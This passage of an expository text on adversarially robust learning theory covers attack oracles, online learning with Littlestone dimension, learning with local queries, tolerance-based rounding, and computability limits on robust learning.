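With a steep $E$, the sampler can replace an attack oracle. Let $E(z)$ be $\ln(1000\,|U|)$ where a classifier errs and 0 elsewhere. If $U(x)$ contains a misclassified point, that point has 1,000 times the weight of all the correctly classified points together, so the sampler returns a misclassified point with probability above 99.9%. An efficient sampler for every $E$ would therefore efficiently find adversarial examples for every efficient classifier, and no one knows how to do this for all neural networks.

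### The perfect attack oracle

A learner with a perfect attack oracle doesn't need a description of $U$. It submits a classifier and a labelled example, and the oracle either returns a point in the perturbation set that the classifier mislabels or certifies that none exists. To handle several kinds of attack at once, the learner can query an oracle for each kind in turn, which is equivalent to querying an attack oracle for the union of their perturbation sets.

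Montasser and colleagues describe tasks on which any algorithm that combines an attack oracle with an ordinary learner may need on the order of $|U|$ attacks, because each attack reveals only one point and the ordinary learner generalises as little as possible from it. An online learner avoids this problem. It receives points one at a time, predicts each point's label before seeing it, and makes a limited number of mistakes on any sequence that some classifier in the class labels correctly. The Littlestone dimension $L$ of a class is the smallest mistake limit that any online learner can guarantee.

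The algorithm in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* cycles through the training examples, submitting each one to the oracle with its current classifier. When the oracle returns a fooling point, the online learner receives that point with the correct label and updates the classifier. Each fooling point is a mistake by the online learner, so there are at most $L$ of them if a perfectly robust classifier exists in the class. The algorithm stops after a full cycle with no fooling points. It needs on the order of $(L + \ln(1/\eta))/\delta$ examples and at most about $L$ times as many oracle calls.

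For rules of the form "at least one of these bits is 1" on strings of 1,000 bits, $L$ is at most 1,000. In some other classes, $L$ is much larger than the VC dimension. A set of a million thresholds on a line has VC dimension 1 but $L \approx 20$, because an opponent can keep choosing the point in the middle of the remaining thresholds. The class of all thresholds on the line has infinite $L$, and no learner can guarantee success on it with a fixed number of attacks, even if it knows the data distribution, because the unknown perturbation sets may place the boundary anywhere between the positive and negative examples. The paper proves that a class is robustly learnable with an attack oracle for every unknown $U$ exactly when $L$ is finite.

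A more elaborate algorithm in the same paper needs a number of examples that depends only on $d$ and $d^*$, but its number of attacks is proportional to $L$ and exponential in $d$ and $d^*$. Montasser says his bagging theorem reduces the exponential factor to a polynomial one.

Unlike a perfect oracle, a real attack program can miss fooling points that exist. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* therefore also considers a learner that faces an actual attacker and updates its classifier after every successful attack. If a perfectly robust classifier exists in the class, the attacker succeeds at most $L$ times, whatever method it uses. A learner that stops updating after training against an imperfect attacker has a weaker guarantee. Its error is small against the same attacker if that attacker does not adapt, but a better attack may still defeat it.

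### Queries about the true class

The attack oracle compares the classifier's output at a perturbed point with the label of the original input. Under the error-region definition, the output must instead match the true label of the perturbed point, which clean examples do not provide.

Gourdeau and colleagues proved in 2019 that random examples alone are then not enough for learning under every distribution, even if the attacker can flip only one bit. If two possible labelling functions agree on a string $x$ but differ on a string $x'$ one flip away, and every example is $x$, the learner sees the same data under both functions. Its label for $x'$ must be wrong under one of them, and its robust error under that function is 1. Such a pair of strings exists whenever two functions in the class agree somewhere and differ somewhere, because any path of single flips from a string where they agree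 to one where they differ must include a flip from agreement to disagreement. The only exceptions are classes with a single function or with one function and its exact opposite.

Assumptions about the distribution help, but only up to a certain budget of bit flips. A monotone conjunction is a rule that outputs 1 if certain bits all equal 1. Gourdeau and colleagues showed that under the uniform distribution on $n$-bit strings, an efficient learner exists if the budget is at most on the order of $\log n$, and none exists for larger budgets. For example, suppose $n = 1000$, the budget is 30, and two rules each require 60 bits to be 1, with no bit in common. Only about one string in $10^{18}$ satisfies either rule, so a million examples will almost certainly all be labeled 0, and the learner cannot tell the rules apart.

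A random string has a 55% chance of having at most 30 zeros among the 60 bits of a given rule. An attacker with 30 flips can then change those zeros to ones, and the altered string satisfies that rule but almost certainly fails the other one. Any classifier mislabels the altered string under one of the two rules, so its robust error, averaged over the two, is at least 27%. If the budget is on the order of $\log n$, the learner can identify a short rule exactly because random strings satisfy it often enough, while a long rule requires so many ones that the attacker rarely reaches a string that satisfies it.

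Local membership queries let the learner ask for the true class of points near its examples, much as a company might pay people to label altered photographs. They do not raise this limit for conjunctions. Changing 30 bits of a random string gives at most about 530 ones, and such a string satisfies a random rule of 60 bits with probability below $10^{-16}$, so a million queries would almost certainly all return 0.

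Local equivalence queries are more powerful. For monotone conjunctions, the learner can run the earlier FIND-S algorithm on the strings the queries return. Each string satisfies the true rule but not the current one, so FIND-S drops at least one bit from its rule. It never drops a bit of the true rule, so the queries return at most $n$ strings. Earlier confirmations remain valid because the current rule only moves closer to the true one. For $n = 1000$ there are $2^{1000}$ possible rules, so by the counting formula for PAC learning, about 70,000 examples are enough for a robust error of 1% with 99% confidence. The learner needs at most 71,000 queries, and the method works for every distribution and every budget.

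However, the query radius must equal the attacker's budget. Suppose that the attacker can flip 30 bits but the queries cover only 29, and that every example is the same string with 31 zeros. One possible rule outputs 1 when a particular 30 of those 31 bits are ones, and another outputs 1 only when all 31 are. Both rules output 0 on every string within 29 flips of the example, so no query can distinguish them. With 30 flips, the attacker can make the first rule output 1 while the second still outputs 0, so the learner again has a robust error of 1 under one of the two rules. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that this happens for a wide variety of classes whenever the query radius is smaller than the budget.

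### Tolerance

Most of these results hold the learner to the exact perturbation set that the attacker uses. Learning with tolerance, which came up in the last section, relaxes this. With a tolerance of $\gamma$, the requirement against an attacker who can move inputs by $r$ is

$$\text{robust error of the output at radius } r \;\leq\; \min_{h}\ \bigl(\text{robust error of } h \text{ at radius } (1+\gamma)r\bigr) + \delta,$$

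where $h$ ranges over the class.

The gap between the two radii allows the learner to round its inputs. The learner chooses a grid such that every point of the space is within $\gamma r$ of a grid point, and its output classifier moves each input to the nearest grid point before applying some $h$ from the class. If the attacker moves $x$ by at most $r$, the grid point is within $(1 + \gamma)r$ of $x$, so a classifier $h$ that is correct on the larger ball is still correct after rounding. For each example, the learner has to check only finitely many grid points, and in $p$ dimensions the logarithm of their number is on the order of $p \ln(1 + 1/\gamma)$.

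With finitely many perturbations per example, a single run of RERM generalises by standard arguments, without a large vote. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* has a bound of this form, on the order of $d\,(\ln d + p \ln(1 + 1/\gamma))/\delta$ examples, up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on $\eta$. Its learner is "almost proper", meaning that its output closely resembles a classifier from the class. Completely proper learning is impossible in general, even with tolerance and a VC dimension of 1.

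For CIFAR-10 images and a tolerance of 10%, $p \ln(1 + 1/\gamma)$ is about 7,400, so the bound on the number of examples is thousands of times larger than the one for ordinary learning. The 2026 theorems remove this factor without using tolerance, but tolerance still gives a simpler learner and a simpler output.

Tolerance also makes the guarantee less sensitive to the exact radius. In the earlier example with class 0 at the point 0 and class 1 at the point 1, the lowest robust error jumps from 0 to 1/2 when the radius reaches 0.5, so a tiny error in the assumed radius can change what the learner must achieve. With a tolerance of 10%, a learner for radius 0.45 is compared with the best classifier at radius 0.495, which makes no errors. Small mistakes in the radius, the distance or the search over the ball are harmless if they fit within this margin. However, the guarantee becomes weak close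 to the jump. A learner for radius 0.48 is compared with the best classifier at radius 0.528, where every classifier has a robust error of at least 1/2.

### When no program can decide what is in the perturbation set

The learners in the sample bounds are mathematical functions that a computer may not be able to carry out. In 2024, Pascale Gourdeau, Tosca Lechner and Ruth Urner studied what changes if a program must be able to run both the learner and the classifier it outputs. A perturbation map $U$ is decidable if some program always halts and correctly reports whether $z$ is in $U(x)$.

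If the map is not decidable, robust learning can be impossible for programs even when the class contains only two simple classifiers. Suppose each computer program $i$ has an input $a_i$ of class 1, an input $b_i$ of class 0 and a middle point $c_i$. The attacker can move $a_i$ to $c_i$ if program $i$ halts, and $b_i$ to $c_i$ if it runs forever. Both classifiers label every $a_i$ and $b_i$ correctly, but one labels all middle points 1 and the other labels them 0.

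If the data are divided equally between $a_i$ and $b_i$ for a single $i$, one of the two classifiers has robust error 0 and the other 1/2. A learner without computational limits can pick the right one, since it knows $U$. But a program that did this for every $i$ could be used to solve the halting problem, by running it on all possible training sets of the required size for program $i$ and checking which label it usually gives to $c_i$. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves the halting problem, so no program can learn this class robustly. Ordinary learning is trivial here, because both classifiers are perfect on clean inputs. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner proved that a class can be learnable by a program in the ordinary sense, and robustly learnable without computational limits, but not robustly learnable by a program.

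The robust error can be uncomputable even when the map is decidable. Suppose that $U(a_i)$ consists of $a_i$ and infinitely many points $(i, 1), (i, 2), (i, 3), \dots$, and that a classifier answers 0 at $(i, t)$ if program $i$ halts within $t$ steps and 1 everywhere else. A program can decide whether a point is in $U(a_i)$ and what the classifier answers there. But deciding whether the classifier errs anywhere in $U(a_i)$ again requires solving the halting problem.

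A learner does not always have to compute the robust error. If the class contains only one classifier, the learner can output it without checking anything. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner found that a program can sometimes learn robustly even when no program can evaluate the robust error.

None of this affects norm balls around 8-bit images, which are finite sets that a program could list in principle. It could matter for perturbation sets that nobody can define precisely, such as all images that a person cannot distinguish from the original. A perfect attack oracle would remove the obstacle in the example with the middle points. The learner could submit the classifier that labels the middle points 0, together with $a_i$ and its label 1. The oracle would return $c_i$ exactly when program $i$ halts, so no program could implement it.
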